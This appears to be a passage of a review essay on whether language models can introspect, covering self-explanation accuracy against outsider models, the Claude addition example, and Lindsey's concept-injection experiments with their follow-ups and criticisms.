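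Even if the hypothesis is right, this kind of advantage may have little practical value. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the target model can submit the edited prompt and see how it responds.

### Accuracy and advantage

A model's explanations can be accurate without being better than an outsider's, or the reverse. Three of the examples in this table are from Li and colleagues, and the temperature example is from Song and colleagues.

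| | Target beats the outsider | Target does not beat the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly accurate** | Qwen on the effect of hints: 83.4% correct, against 58.1% for Llama | Llama-3.1-8B on its own features: 76.2 out of 100, against 77.0 for a near-copy |
| **Mostly inaccurate** | Llama on the effect of patching its own activations: 48.6% correct, against 41.7% for Qwen | Models on their own temperature: about as good as guessing, like the outsiders |

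Llama's explanations of patching are the case most likely to mislead, because someone might rely on them simply because Llama is explaining itself. They are better than Qwen's, so Llama does explain itself better than another model can here, but they are still wrong more than half the time.

Someone who wants a description of a feature could ask either Llama model. The tie doesn't make the target's descriptions less useful, but their accuracy isn't evidence that the target has special access to its own features.

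The accuracy of a model's explanations of itself and its lead over another model can move in opposite directions. Between the first and revised versions of the hint experiment, Qwen's explanations of itself became more accurate, but its lead over Llama fell from 48 points to 25 because Llama improved more. A reader who looked only at the lead would think that Qwen's self-knowledge had nearly halved.

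A model's advantage in explaining itself also depends on how accurate the other model is. If Llama were right about Qwen 95% of the time, Qwen could lead by at most 5 points, even if it were always right about itself. A test with easy questions can therefore fail to detect self-knowledge. Comparing Qwen with a badly prepared model exaggerates its self-knowledge, as Llama's early score of 14.6% shows.

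### Predicting an answer and describing how the model reached it

Most of the studies in the first table test whether an explanation predicts what a model will do. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, not an account of the model's internal computation. Guo and colleagues use "introspection" for explanations that match a model's own behaviour, and do not claim that models have complete access to their computations.

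The distinction matters because a false description of a process can predict its results perfectly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model described the school method of carrying the 1, but it had combined an estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. Carrying the 1 gives the same answer.

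Suppose a predictor reads Claude's explanation and has to guess Claude's answer to 48 plus 27. The predictor adds 8 and 7, carries the 1 and gets 75, which is also what Claude will say if it adds correctly. The explanation would work equally well for any other sum that Claude gets right, so it could get full marks on a simulatability test. An explanation that described any other correct method of addition would also pass, because all correct methods give the same answers.

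An intervention inside the model could distinguish between the two accounts. Suppose researchers made the path for the last digit treat the 9 in 59 as a 1, without affecting the estimate. If Claude used the school method, it would add 6 and 1 to get 7, with nothing to carry, and answer 87. If it used parallel paths, the estimate would still put the sum between 88 and 97, so it would answer 97, the only number in that range ending in 7. Unlike its correct answers, Claude's mistakes might also contain clues about its method.

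If another model were asked how Claude adds, it would probably describe carrying too, since that is how people usually explain addition. Nisbett and Wilson's observers matched the participants' explanations in much the same way.

A model's correct description of a mechanism doesn't prove introspection either. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to work out why a model behaved as it did. In one, the model ignored a calculator's wrong result without saying so and reported the right one, apparently because it had worked out the answer itself. In another, the model kept giving a wrong answer even though its own reasoning had reached the right one, apparently because it had memorised the problem with an incorrect answer. In all four cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.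 If an outsider can guess what happened inside a model, the model's own correct account might also be a guess.

The questions in the experiments on features and patching were about a model's internals. But the questions contained the feature or activation, so the experiments did not test whether a model can notice something about its own state while answering.

### Planting a state inside the model

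Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tests this without an outside explainer. In *concept injection*, the researcher changes a model's activations in a known way and then asks the model whether it notices. The researcher knows the right answer and can compare the model's reports with and without the change.

To find a pattern for the concept of dust, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and recorded its activations just before it replied. Subtracting the average for many other words removed whatever such prompts have in common. The next step was to add the pattern to the model's activations at one layer during a new conversation:

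altered activation = normal activation + strength × pattern for "dust"

In that conversation, researchers tell the model that they may inject "thoughts" into it, then ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about. A reply counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and identifies the concept correctly. The order matters because the model could otherwise write "dust", notice that the word was out of place and infer that something had happened.

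Lindsey tested several Claude models on 50 concepts. The best, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time, and only when the injection used the most effective layer and strength. The best layer for Opus 4.1 was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Some versions trained to avoid refusing requests often gave false alarms. Models not yet trained to be assistants showed no ability to tell whether a concept had been injected.

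Opus 4.1 failed about 80% of the time even under the best conditions. It often missed weak injections. In one trial with the pattern for "ocean", it denied detecting a thought, then added that the ocean remained calm. Under a very strong injection of "dust", it described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one.

The successes also contained details that nobody could check. In one, Opus called the injected thought overly intense. Lindsey accepts only that the model detected an injection and identified the concept, and says the rest may be made up. A single self-report can therefore combine a grounded observation with an invented description, which makes it hard for a user to know how much to believe.

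Injecting a pattern might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey therefore used the same injections with unrelated questions that the model normally answered "no", and it did not answer "yes" more often. The model may also have claimed to detect a thought because the injection made it more likely to talk about dust. In another version, the prompt let the model discuss any concept if it detected nothing, so it could have mentioned dust either way. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

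Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model why it did something. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense. The model's next reply normally described the word as an accident. But if Lindsey added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the word appeared, the reply could describe the word as intended.

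This suggests that the model's account of its earlier reply depends partly on its earlier activations, not just on the text. But the account was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word. So a self-report can be caused partly by a model's internal state and still give the wrong explanation of its behaviour.

### Follow-ups and criticisms of concept injection

Other researchers have since found similar effects in models that anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mentions a replication with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports signs that a Qwen model of the same size and a Llama model with 70 billion weights can detect injections. But the prompt made a large difference. A document with favourable information about introspection improved Qwen's accuracy and reduced Llama's from 75.2% to 37.9%. Signs of an injection also weakened in the models'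 final layers, so a model's output may not reflect all the information in its earlier layers.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that models are much better at detecting an injected concept than at identifying it. This makes detection more important as evidence, but also more open to other explanations. If we inject "dust", the model may say "dust" because the injection makes that word more likely, without any awareness of its state. Making "dust" more likely shouldn't make the model report that someone has tampered with its activations. But answering "yes" is much easier than naming a concept, and a general increase in "yes" answers would look like detection.

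Such a push does exist in some experiments. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) cites work by Hahami and colleagues, who found that it explained part of the apparent success on yes-or-no questions, but not all of their results, because some success remained on a harder version with ten sentences. *A mechanistic study* avoids the problem with a task in which the text stays the same, the model has to choose between ten positions and "none", and only the first token of its answer counts. A lean towards "yes" would not help it choose the right position.

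Singh and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that the model may only be detecting that something is unusual. They found that models which reported injections could not reliably distinguish them from matching changes to their input text. If a model reports an injected thought both when a pattern is added to its activations and when the prompt contains an odd word, the report doesn't show that the model can tell a change in its activations from a change in its input. Singh and colleagues would require evidence of computation about the model's own processing, as well as privileged access.

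Lindsey also wanted evidence that the model represents the fact that it has a certain thought, and doesn't just turn the thought into words. Lindsey considers yes-or-no detection indirect evidence, because the model has to do more than repeat the concept, but acknowledges that the experiments don't show such a representation directly.

*A mechanistic study* argues that detecting something unusual can count as introspection, rather than being an alternative to it. On its definition, a model has introspective access to a change if its report depends on the change, reaches the answer by an internal route and doesn't directly translate the change into words. This seems reasonable for a narrow claim about access. But a model that can tell only that something is odd would be little help to someone who wants to know why it rejected a job applicant.

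It is also unclear how far results with artificial patterns apply to states that arise naturally. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports a moderate overlap between the parts of a model involved in reporting injected signals and those involved in reporting signals already present. This suggests the two abilities are related but not identical.

Privileged access is harder to establish with injection experiments, even if a model detects injections reliably, because an outsider who sees only the conversation is at a disadvantage. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* includes an observer model that reads the conversation up to the question and judges whether an injection took place. Nothing in that text depends on the injection, so the observer can only guess. An outsider that received the activations might detect the change as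 well as the target does, or better.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* leaves open whether models have privileged access without fine-tuning. It proposes to test this by training a different model to predict the original model's responses, which would add an outside explainer to the experiment.
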